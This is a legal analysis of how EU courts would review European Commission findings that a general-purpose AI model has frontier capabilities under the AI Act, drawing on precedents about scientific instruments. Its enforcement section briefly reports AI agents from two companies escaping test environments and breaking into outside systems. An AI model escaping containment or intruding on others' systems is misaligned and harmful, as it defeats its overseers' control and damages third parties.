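# Judicial review of European Commission findings on AI model capabilities

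## The frontier test in the AI Act and the rules of judicial review

The Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. Every provider, meaning the company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, has some duties under that chapter. Providers of the most capable models, legally named "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have more. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists among the extra duties evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules through its AI Office.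 Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A provider that disagrees with the Commission about its model can go to the EU courts in Luxembourg. Judges there review the Commission's decision rather than testing the model and deciding for themselves how capable it is. They examine some parts of a decision closely and others lightly, and a finding of frontier capability (a finding that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models) contains both kinds. The Commission's enforcement powers are only months old, so the best guide to how judges would treat such a finding is how they have treated other technical findings, on subjects ranging from microscopes to bank supervision.

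### High-impact capabilities and the two routes into the class

The legal test is a comparison. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines high-impact capabilities in point 64 as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition does not list those models or specify a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), a score, or a margin within which a slightly weaker model still "matches" a stronger one. It is also unclear whether a model must match the leaders in every area, or whether it is enough to equal them in, say, programming while trailing in biology.

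"Recorded" is an odd word to find there, and it may turn out to matter. It suggests capabilities that somebody has measured and written down, as opposed to capabilities a model might have but nobody has shown. Point 63 of the same article also leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. So a laboratory's unreleased model probably cannot raise the bar for everyone else, however strong it is. (Probably: "placing on the market" in the Act means the EU market, and it is uncertain how to treat a model on sale only elsewhere.)

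Article 51(1) has two routes into the class. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, route (a) covers a model that has high-impact capabilities. The evaluation must rest on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", such as indicators and benchmarks. A model enters this way by operation of law, without a Commission decision, though the provider must notify the Commission.

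Route (b) requires a designation, a Commission decision that places a named model in the class. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must find that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those in route (a), having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. The words "or an impact" widen the class considerably, because a model that is less capable than the leading ones but has an enormous number of users could enter by route (b).

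Article 51(1)(b) measures equivalence against route (a), and therefore against the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the preamble, uses a slightly different standard, under which a model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those that the compute threshold captures. The two standards gave much the same result when the threshold was new, but they diverge as the leading models improve and the threshold stays the same. A provider whose model is close to the old threshold but well behind the leading models would have good reason to rely on the wording of the article. It would have a decent argument, since a recital helps judges interpret an article but cannot override it.

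### The compute presumption and Annex XIII

Comparing capabilities is hard, so the legislature added a shortcut. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Recital 111 explains that the legislature chose this measure because, at the time of the Act, training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

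The count is cumulative and includes every activity used to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first phase of learning from data), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If a provider uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for generating data and fine-tuning, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 passes the threshold, although neither figure does alone.

The presumption lets the Commission rely on a model's training compute instead of having to prove its capabilities. The provider can still try to show under the Article 52 procedure that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission must compare the model's capabilities with the frontier itself when the model falls below the threshold, when nobody can establish the compute, or when it prefers not to base a decision on compute alone.

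Annex XIII lists the criteria for that work. Prighter's online copy, *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, for which estimated cost, training time or energy use can stand in, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The remaining criteria concern the model's capabilities and reach: benchmarks and evaluations, including of its autonomy and the tools it can access; its impact on the internal market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it; and its number of registered end-users. The annex gives the criteria no weights, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission could designate a model that scores weakly on some of them.

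A judge can check part of this against documents. The rest calls for judgment.

| Element of the test | Measurable fact | Matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The total number of operations, above or below 10^25 | How to estimate it when the provider's records are missing or in dispute |
| Parameters and data | Number of parameters, size of the data set | Quality of the data set |
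| Benchmarks | The score a model got, under stated conditions | Whether the benchmark is "appropriate", and how much the score reveals about capability |
| Users | Registered business users and end-users | Whether that reach amounts to an equivalent impact |
| "Match or exceed" | The published results of both models | Which models count as the most advanced, and how close is close enough |

The comparison in the last row is also difficult because the comparison group changes. A model that matched the leaders in January may be well behind them by autumn, even if nobody has changed it. The compute presumption has the opposite problem because it stays fixed until someone amends it, and meanwhile it covers more and more models that are far behind the leaders.

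The Act's remedy is Article 51(3), which obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when that is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a measure that adjusts details of a law and that the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' ministers) can block. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), written for the news service MLex, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission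 had not committed to one.

The legislature left the test unchanged when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It delays the rules on high-risk AI systems, adds prohibitions and gives the AI Office new powers over some AI systems. It does not change the definition of high-impact capabilities, Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XIII, and the Commission keeps its power to amend the thresholds by delegated act.

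### The courts and the action for annulment

The General Court is the first to hear companies' challenges to Commission decisions, and it reviews both fact and law. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court on points of law only. Both courts belong to an institution called the Court of Justice of the European Union, the name used in the Treaties and the AI Act.

Under this division, only the General Court weighs the evidence in a dispute about benchmarks. If it accepts the Commission's reading of a set of test results, the provider cannot ask the Court of Justice to weigh them again. The provider can still argue that the General Court applied the wrong legal standard, gave inadequate reasons or distorted the evidence, meaning that it read a document in a way the document plainly does not allow. In some appeals, an Advocate General, who is a member of the Court of Justice,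 first proposes a solution in a non-binding opinion.

The provider would have two months to bring an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The period runs from the publication of the act or its notification to the applicant or, failing both, from the day the applicant learned of it. The General Court's Rules of Procedure add ten days on account of distance. The courts enforce the limit strictly, so a provider that spends this time negotiating with the AI Office can lose its case before the court considers any arguments about the model.

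Article 263 has four grounds of challenge. Lack of competence means that the institution had no power to adopt the act. Infringement of an essential procedural requirement covers, among other things, a failure to hear the provider or an inadequate statement of reasons. A statement of reasons must explain the decision well enough for its addressee to understand it and a court to review it. Infringement of the Treaties, or of any rule of law relating to their application, is the broad ground, covering misreadings of the AI Act, factual errors and flawed assessments. Misuse of powers means using a power for a purpose other than the one the legislature intended, and applicants seldom prove it.

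If the action succeeds, the court annuls the decision and the Commission must take the steps needed to comply with the judgment. The court does not substitute its own classification, so the Commission can adopt a new decision based on better evidence. For fines, however, the courts have unlimited jurisdiction and can change the amount. Bringing an action does not suspend the decision, so the provider must meet the extra duties while the case runs unless it obtains interim measures from a judge.

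Judges assess the lawfulness of a decision on the facts and the law as they stood when the institution adopted it. This rule matters a great deal here because the comparison group, the "most advanced" models, keeps changing. A provider might well wait two years for judgment, and by then the models that were most advanced at the time of the decision could be outdated. The court would still ask whether the provider's model matched the most advanced models on the date of the decision. Likewise, the Commission could not defend a weak decision by pointing to abilities the model acquired later. Changes after the decision belong in a request to the Commission for reassessment, which a provider can make at the earliest six months after a designation under Article 52 of the AI Act.

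### Limited review and the implausibility test

The courts have a standard formula for reviewing complex assessments, which they repeat with small variations across very different fields. The General Court recently restated it in *Fincantieri NexTech SpA v European Commission* (1 October 2025), a case about underwater sonar. Fincantieri NexTech, an Italian company, led a consortium of 28 members that applied for money from the European Defence Fund for a project called Nessos. Expert evaluators gave the proposal 2 points out of 5 for excellence and disruptive potential, and its total score fell below the minimum. The Commission refused the grant, and the company sued and lost.

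At paragraph 20, the General Court set out its role when an authority has compared many projects in complex scientific and technical fields. The judges check whether the authority followed the procedural rules and gave reasons, whether the facts are materially accurate, and whether there was a manifest error of assessment or a misuse of powers. Within those limits the authority has a margin of discretion, and the judges do not substitute their own view for the authority's.

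To establish a "manifest" error, the applicant must produce evidence (paragraph 23) that is "sufficient to make the factual assessments used in that act implausible" (paragraph 21). The error need not be obvious, but the plea fails if the assessment "may still be accepted as true or valid" despite that evidence.

This test is demanding because a provider would not win by showing that its own account of its model is the better one. Two respectable sets of benchmarks might disagree, with the first placing the model level with the leaders and the second placing it behind them. If the Commission relied on the first set and had sensible reasons for doing so, the second set alone would show only that experts could disagree. The Commission's finding would still be plausible, so it would stand. This is an inference from a case about sonar, but paragraph 21 is hard to read any other way.

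Review is much closer on other points, and one dispute in the case shows the difference. The evaluators had called the number of small and medium-sized enterprises in the consortium "low". Whether subcontractors counted, or only full members, was a question of law. The General Court relied on the wording of the fund's own rules to hold that subcontractors count, as the Commission accepted. The number of such firms was a question of fact, and the parties eventually agreed that it was 6 of 28, or 7 of 29 with the subcontractor. Whether that number was low fell within the Commission's wide margin, and the judges found the evaluators' description "entirely plausible" (paragraphs 92 to 94).

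An AI case would divide in much the same way. Whether compute spent on synthetic data counts towards the 10^25 threshold is a question of law, on which the Commission gets no margin of discretion. The number of operations used in training is a question of fact. Whether the model's results "match" those of the leaders is an appraisal, where the implausibility test would most disadvantage the provider.

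The General Court reviewed the facts closely. The evaluators had marked Nessos down because it relied on another project, SWAT-SHOAL, to control swarms of underwater vehicles, and SWAT-SHOAL did not yet have its funding. The company replied that the two projects were independent. The court went through the proposal passage by passage (paragraphs 37 to 45). It agreed with the company that "interdependence" in one passage referred to the two calls for proposals and not to the projects, but it concluded from the text as a whole that Nessos depended at least partly on SWAT-SHOAL. It then turned to the evaluators' verdict that this dependence was a "tremendous risk", and asked only whether the company had made that verdict implausible. The company had not, because it could point to no passage explaining what the consortium would do if SWAT-SHOAL failed.

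The company also pointed out that the Commission had eventually funded SWAT-SHOAL. This argument failed because the funding was uncertain when the evaluators did their work and would not have guaranteed results (paragraphs 52 to 54).

A provider can challenge an assessment without rival evidence by pointing to a contradiction within it. At paragraph 77 the General Court accepted that such a contradiction can make an assessment implausible. The company argued that the evaluators had contradicted themselves by calling the industry's cross-border cooperation with small firms "good" while also saying that a deeper cooperation was "not convincingly presented". The judges rejected the plea because the two remarks concerned different parts of the criterion. The principle is still useful to providers, since a designation that draws on seven criteria and several test results could contain contradictions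 in many places.

In these judgments, "discretion" refers to both policy discretion and technical appraisal. Policy discretion is a choice among lawful aims, such as how high to set the compute threshold or which models to examine first. Technical appraisal is an attempt to answer a question correctly, such as whether one model is as capable as another. The courts often apply the same formula to both, though scholars dispute whether technical appraisal deserves the same deference.

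*Fincantieri* states the formula clearly but is a less than ideal precedent for AI models. The company was seeking public money, and the General Court started from the Commission's wide discretion over grants (paragraph 19), whereas a provider contesting a designation would be resisting new duties backed by fines. Other judgments also require more of the authority than paragraph 20 alone suggests. Under the duty of careful examination, it must look at all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, and since *Tetra Laval*, a merger case, judges have had a test for the quality of the evidence.

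## Which Commission acts on an AI model can be challenged

Under Article 263, a company can challenge a Commission act in the EU courts only if the act has binding legal effects and distinctly changes the company's legal position. Judges look at the substance of a document, so a letter can meet this test even if a document called a "decision" does not. Preparatory steps cannot be challenged on their own. In 1981, the Court of Justice declared inadmissible IBM's challenge to a statement of objections, the document that lists the Commission's charges in a competition case. IBM could first answer the charges and, if it lost, challenge the final decision along with any flaws in the steps that led to it.

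The table below lists the acts under Article 52 of the AI Act in roughly the order a provider would encounter them. The last column is an inference from the general test.

| Step | Effect on the provider | Open to an action? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies its model, Article 52(1) | The duties follow from the Act itself | No, because the Commission has not acted |
| The Commission rejects the provider's arguments, Article 52(3) | The model stays in the class | Very probably |
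| The Commission designates an unnotified model, Article 52(1) | Duties reach back in time, and a fine may follow | Yes |
| The scientific panel sends an alert, Article 90 | None yet | No, preparatory |
| The Commission designates a model under Article 52(4) | Duties start when the provider learns of the decision | Yes |
| The Commission puts the model on its public list, Article 52(6) | Publicity | Usually not |
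| The Commission refuses to reassess, Article 52(5) | The designation continues | Probably, if the request contains new facts |

### Models that the Act classifies by itself

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this can mean notifying before training begins. Providers allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the large pre-training run and to notify if the estimate passes 10^25 operations. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider estimated it.

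The Act itself puts the model in the class, so the Commission has so far done nothing that a court could annul. A provider that thinks the compute presumption is wrong for its model cannot realistically challenge the Act either. The two-month period for doing so ended in 2024, and a company must also show that a legislative act concerns it directly and individually, which is very hard when the rule applies to every model above a threshold.

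A provider can obtain a decision to challenge by submitting arguments with its notification. If the Commission rejects them, the provider can challenge the rejection in court. In that action it can also argue that the threshold is unlawful, because Article 277 of the Treaty allows a party to contest a general rule indirectly when a decision is based on it. Waiting for the Commission to act without notifying it is much riskier, since the duties apply in the meantime and failure to notify can lead to a fine.

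As worded, Article 52(1) applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute was used to train it. But in a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission takes the view that providers currently have to notify it only if a model passes the compute threshold or, for modified versions of models already at the frontier, a related threshold. Suppose a provider trains a very efficient model that matches the most capable ones but used only 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The model legally belongs to the systemic-risk class, but on the Commission's reading the provider need not notify the Commission. A designation would be the first act that this provider could challenge.

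### Contesting the capability or only the risk

Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue that, "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", its model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. "That requirement" means having high-impact capabilities. If this wording is taken literally, the provider must concede that its model is as capable as the leading models and can dispute only whether it presents systemic risks. The provider would then be unable to rebut the compute presumption.

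The European Commission reads the clause more generously. At paragraph 34 of the guidelines it accepts that a provider can contest the capability itself. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a model without those capabilities cannot present one. The provider bears the burden of producing the evidence. This is probably the better reading, since a legislature that writes "presumed" normally expects somebody to be able to prove the opposite. It is still only the Commission's reading, and the guidelines themselves acknowledge that the Court has the last word on what the Act means. (How far guidelines bind the Commission is a separate question.)

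A provider that concedes the capability and disputes only the risk seems to have almost no chance of success. The Commission will not count safety measures, whether taken or planned, because in its view the risk still exists and the provider must keep managing it. A provider with excellent filters against misuse therefore stays in the class. It would have to argue from the model's own characteristics, and it is hard to think of a general-purpose frontier model that is harmless by nature.

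The word "manifestly" in the guidelines may also be disputed in court. At paragraph 37, the Commission says it will check whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Article 52(2) requires the arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated" and does not include "manifestly", although the similar rebuttal clause for gatekeepers in the Digital Markets Act does. If the Commission rejected serious evidence because the doubt it raised was not manifest, the provider could argue, as a point of law, that the Commission had applied a stricter test than the legislature wrote.

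As for the evidence, the Commission asks for whatever the provider knows at the time of notification about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. The results can be forecasts, for instance from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. It "strongly" advises providers to add:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data
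- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output
- the expected use of tools, and the expected context length (how much material the model can take in at once)

The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It treats the frontier as moving and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider notifying today has a much better case if its model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations than if it was trained with twenty times as many. If the provider notifies before training, it and the Commission will be arguing about a model that does not exist yet.

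### When the Commission says no

In the guidelines, the Commission undertakes to send the provider a draft decision, hear it and give it access to the Commission's file before rejecting its arguments. The final decision will contain reasons. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties, and if the Commission rejects them, those duties will have applied since the model first met the condition.

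A court is unlikely to treat a rejection as immune from challenge just because the guidelines describe it as having "confirmed" the model's status. The Commission could rely on that word to argue that the Act had already classified the model, so the rejection changed nothing and there is nothing to annul. But an acceptance takes the model out of the class and ends the extra duties once the provider learns of it. It therefore changes the provider's legal position, and a refusal to adopt an act is generally open to challenge if the act itself would have been. Recital 169 of the Act also describes all Commission decisions under it as subject to review. If rejections were immune, a provider might have to break the rules and wait for a fine to get a hearing before a judge, a result the EU courts try to avoid.

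Silence from the Commission may be a bigger practical problem, because Article 52(3) sets no deadline for its answer. The remedy is a separate action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty. The provider formally calls on the Commission to act, waits two months, and then has two more months to sue.

If the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. The Commission can then replace the acceptance with a rejection, which the provider could challenge in the same way. The Commission can also still designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria.

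### Designation, the list and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model in two ways, which differ in when the provider's duties begin. Under Article 52(1), it can designate a model that presents systemic risks and of which it has not been notified. The Commission treats the duties as running from the day the model met the condition, so the designation can put a provider in breach for a period before the decision. Under Article 52(4), the Commission designates a model on the basis of Annex XIII, and the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. Both decisions name a particular model and bind its provider, so both are open to challenge. A provider that misses the two-month deadline for a challenge generally cannot dispute the designation later, even in an action against a fine that depends on it.

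Either designation may also last longer than the provider expects, because the Commission treats everything the provider builds on a large pre-training run, before or after release, as the same model. On that view, a provider could not escape a designation by releasing an updated version under a new name.

An Article 52(4) designation may follow a qualified alert. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must give reasons for the alert, but the Commission does not have to follow it. The alert is therefore preparatory, like the charges in the IBM case, and a provider that disagrees with the panel can contest the alert's reasoning only by challenging a later designation.

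Article 52(6) obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. An entry normally just reports a status that the Act or a designation has already created, so there would be nothing separate to annul. But if the Commission mistakenly listed a model that was below the threshold and that it had never designated, the entry would be the only official act treating it as a model with systemic risk, and the provider would have a fair argument that the entry had legal effects. A decision to publish information that the provider regards as a trade secret would probably be open to challenge at once, because no later judgment could make the information secret again.

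The last step is reassessment, which a provider can request by giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider can challenge that new decision. It is less clear that the provider can challenge a refusal to reassess, because under Article 52(5) the Commission "may" reassess and need only take the request into account. The answer probably depends on the content of the request. The courts do not hear actions against acts that merely confirm an earlier decision, since otherwise anyone could restart an expired deadline by asking again. A refusal that deals with new facts, such as the release of much more capable models, does more than confirm the original designation.

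The reassessment rules have a gap that matters more each year. In the wording published by the European Commission, Article 52(5) covers only models designated under Article 52(4), not those classified through the compute presumption, which can fall behind the frontier just as fast. Article 52(2) lets a provider submit arguments "with" its notification but does not provide for a second attempt. The provider could still send the Commission new evidence later, but it would have trouble showing that the Commission had a duty to reply.

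### Evaluations and fines

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the board of member state representatives. It can do so either to check a provider's compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks of models already in the class. Testing an unclassified model to find out whether it has reached the frontier does not clearly serve either purpose. An alert from the scientific panel may provide a basis for the test, since Article 90 allows the Commission to use its investigative powers to assess the matter raised. Without an alert, a provider below the threshold would have an arguable objection to being tested.

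Under Article 92, reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*, a request for access to a model must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A provider that refuses access can be fined, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*. An access decision therefore binds the provider and should be open to challenge immediately. The test results are only evidence, which the provider can contest when the Commission relies on them in a decision.

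The courts have the most power over fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response before deciding. Under their unlimited jurisdiction, the courts may "cancel, reduce or increase" the fine, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, so a provider that sues risks a larger fine.

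Unlimited jurisdiction covers the amount of the fine but not the classification of the model, which gets the ordinary review for legality. One case can still raise both issues. Suppose the Commission fines a provider for failing to assess systemic risks, and the model was classified as posing systemic risk only because of the presumption, with no earlier decision. The provider could then argue that the model never had high-impact capabilities, and the General Court would have to address that argument before considering the amount.

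### Implementing Regulation 2026/1755

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed rules for evaluations and fine proceedings. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, weights (the numbers it learns in training) and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set minimum speed and capacity requirements, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful.

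The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This is sensible because a provider that saw the test questions could train its model to answer them. But it leaves the provider without its own record of the tests, so it would need the Commission's records to prove that the evaluators set up the model badly.

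The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider their ownership, staff and funding links, their earlier appointments, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and the regulation does not expressly exclude a member who took part in an alert about the same model. The provider can submit reasoned observations if it doubts an expert's independence or competence. The Commission can end the appointment on the basis of these observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria. An appointment is probably preparatory, so a provider whose objection fails would have to raise it again when it challenges the final decision.

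In proceedings for a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file, and they may not show it to their client. If the file contains a rival's unpublished test results, an outside expert will have to judge the comparison without help from the engineers who built the provider's model. No one gets access to the internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel.

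The regulation also allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The provider could challenge such an order. It might also argue that an implementing regulation, which is supposed to contain only detailed arrangements and safeguards, cannot create such a large power if the Act does not grant it.

Designation has the least detailed procedure, although it is the decision that depends most on comparing a model with its rivals. None of the hearing and file rules apply to it or to a rejection under Article 52(3), because Article 1 limits the regulation to evaluations and to proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider facing designation must rely on more general law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before an adverse individual measure, access to the file and a reasoned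 decision, but it does not specify a number of days or a procedure for showing confidential data to outside experts. Article 94 of the AI Act applies the minimum of ten working days for comments in the EU's market surveillance rules, except in urgent cases. Whether this covers designations is arguable, since Article 94 is in the part of the Act on supervision and Article 52 is not. In the guidelines, the Commission promises a draft decision to a provider whose arguments it intends to reject, but makes no such promise for designations.

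### Enforcement since August 2026

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") (2026) reports more than 30 recipients.

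The AI Office called these documents "simple" requests for information. In competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and therefore cannot challenge it in court. The AI Act does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request as well as for misleading answers. A provider that considered a request excessive could reasonably argue that it was binding, and so open to challenge, even though it was called "simple".

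The best-known inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped test environments during the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

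These inquiries concern what the companies did, not whether their models belong in the class. Neither the European Commission's page on Article 52 nor its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* links to a list of models or a designation. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, updated on 5 November, introduces the panel's 60 experts and records a special meeting in October on loss of control, but mentions no qualified alert. The Commission may still have made a designation without publicising it, because a designation takes effect when the provider receives it.

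## Cases that compared machines, from electron microscopes to supercomputers

For years, a European customs rule let universities import research equipment free of duty unless a European firm made an instrument "of equivalent scientific value", which the Commission had to decide. Several universities bought Japanese or American machines, the Commission replied that a European one was equivalent, and some of the disputes reached the European courts in Luxembourg. The sums were small, but the cases resemble a dispute about frontier capability because a legal consequence depended on whether one piece of technology equalled another.

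### A comparison tied to the buyer's research

Under the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC) No 1798/75* (1975), officials had to compare the characteristics and specifications of the two instruments. They then asked whether the European one could serve the same scientific purposes and whether its performance "would be comparable". (This is the original wording. The Council replaced the article from 1980 but kept the condition about equivalent scientific value.)

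An institute at the University of Groningen had imported a 200-kilovolt electron microscope from the Japanese maker JEOL, while the Philips alternative reached only 120 kilovolts. The institute said that tests in both makers' laboratories had shown the JEOL to be "far superior". In the European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Mr Advocate General* (1984), Advocate General VerLoren van Themaat thought that this superiority alone was no reason for the Commission to grant the exemption, because the institute had not shown that its research needed the extra performance. On this view, a weaker instrument could be equivalent to a stronger one if the difference did not matter for the buyer's work.

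### The Munich microscope

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991). Between June 1979 and March 1981, the technical university in Munich imported a JEOL microscope, the JSM-35C, for its chemists, biologists and geologists. The customs office initially admitted it duty-free, but in 1982 demanded 31,110 Deutschmarks in customs duty and 3,746 in import turnover tax. When the university objected, the office referred the question to the Commission, which decided in July 1983 that Philips made an equivalent instrument, the PSEM 500 X.

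The university sued in Germany, and the case reached the Bundesfinanzhof, the country's highest tax court. A national court cannot declare a Commission decision invalid, so the Bundesfinanzhof asked the Court of Justice to rule on the decision's validity. In earlier customs disputes, the Court had said that it would intervene only for a manifest error or a misuse of powers, because the questions were technical. The German judges doubted that this was enough. They thought courts had to be able to review both the fact-finding and the application of the legal criteria, however technical the comparison.

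The Court of Justice did not take up the invitation to review the technical comparison more closely. It accepted at paragraph 13 that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal" when it carries out complex technical evaluations. But at paragraph 14 it added that where an institution has such a power, procedural guarantees are "of even more fundamental importance". The guarantees include:

- the duty of careful examination
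- the right of the person concerned to make their views known
- the right to an adequately reasoned decision

The Court explained that judges can verify whether the factual and legal conditions for using the power were met only in this way. Judges who will not redo a technical comparison need another reason to trust it, and a sound procedure provides one.

The Commission had failed on every count, most embarrassingly on the experts. According to *Commission Decision 83/348/EEC* (1983), the group that examined the microscope met on 30 May 1983 and consisted of representatives of all the member states. The Groningen case gives an idea of who such representatives were, since the Commission conceded there that the delegates came from the ministries responsible for customs and were not scientific or technical experts. In the Munich case it admitted that it always followed the group's opinion,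 because it had no other source of information about the instruments.

The Court held that the group could not do its job properly unless its members had the necessary technical knowledge or took advice from people who did. It looked for that knowledge in chemistry, biology and "geographical sciences", the fields in which the university would use the microscope. Neither the minutes of the meeting nor the hearing showed that the group had any such knowledge (paragraph 22). On that reasoning, a group of specialists in microscope design might not have been enough either.

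The procedure also gave the university no opportunity to explain its position to the group, comment on the information before the group or respond to its recommendation. The Court noted that the importing institution knows best which technical features its work requires (paragraph 24). The university should have been able to put its case during the procedure and, where necessary, comment on the documents the Commission took into account.

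*University of Groningen v Inspecteur der Invoerrechten en Accijnzen, Groningen* (European Court of Justice, 1984) shows why access to documents matters. Philips stood to gain from a finding that its microscope was equivalent, and it supplied much of the evidence for that finding. It had written reports on the microscope's equivalence, which the university managed to see only after the decision. The Commission also told the Court that the Dutch authorities had used Philips's specialised laboratory when they examined the question.

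The Commission had copied its reasons from a decision of December 1981. The copied text did not explain scientifically why the Philips instrument was equivalent, so the university could not tell whether the Commission had made a mistake (paragraph 27). The Commission had used the same stock phrases about "resolution power" and suitability for research in the European Commission's *Commission Decision 82/965/EEC* (1982), an earlier refusal for the same model. The Court had accepted similarly brief reasons in its Groningen judgment, and as late as January 1989 an Advocate General, Darmon (1989), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon*, considered it sufficient for the Commission to name the rival instruments and their makers. He argued that a buyer who had surveyed the market could work out the rest.

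The Court declared the Munich decision invalid without deciding whether the Philips microscope was equivalent. This may be the most useful part of the case for a provider contesting a designation, because the provider could win by showing that the Commission made the comparison badly, without having to prove that its own model was less capable than the most advanced models.

In paragraph 19, the Court said that the authorities could refuse the exemption only if their investigation had established "for certain" that an equivalent instrument existed. Taken literally, this would be a very high bar for a finding of frontier capability, and a provider's lawyers will surely quote it. It probably does not apply to the AI Act, because the Court was applying a regulation meant to let scientific equipment in "by all possible means", with refusal as the exception. The AI Act works through a presumption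 and an overall assessment, and nothing in Article 51 suggests that the Commission must be certain.

Mendes, in *Discretion, Care and Public Interests in the EU Administration*, calls the Munich judgment the hallmark of the case law on careful and impartial examination. In her account, EU judges have looked closely at how the Commission conducts complex technical assessments, but have arguably avoided reviewing its appraisals of the public interest. She doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the two. A finding of frontier capability may support her view. How large a gap between two models still counts as a "match" depends partly on the technical question of measurement error and partly on the Commission's view of how many models it should supervise in the public interest.

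### Losing in court and refusing again

The Commission may reach the same result after a court annuls its decision on procedural grounds. In March 1983 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision that two American computers leased by two Brussels universities, Control Data's Cyber 170-720 and 170-750, were not scientific instruments. The Court could not establish that the Commission had applied clear criteria, so it sent the matter back without ruling on the computers' status. Seven months later the Commission again found that they were not scientific instruments, and gave fuller reasons.

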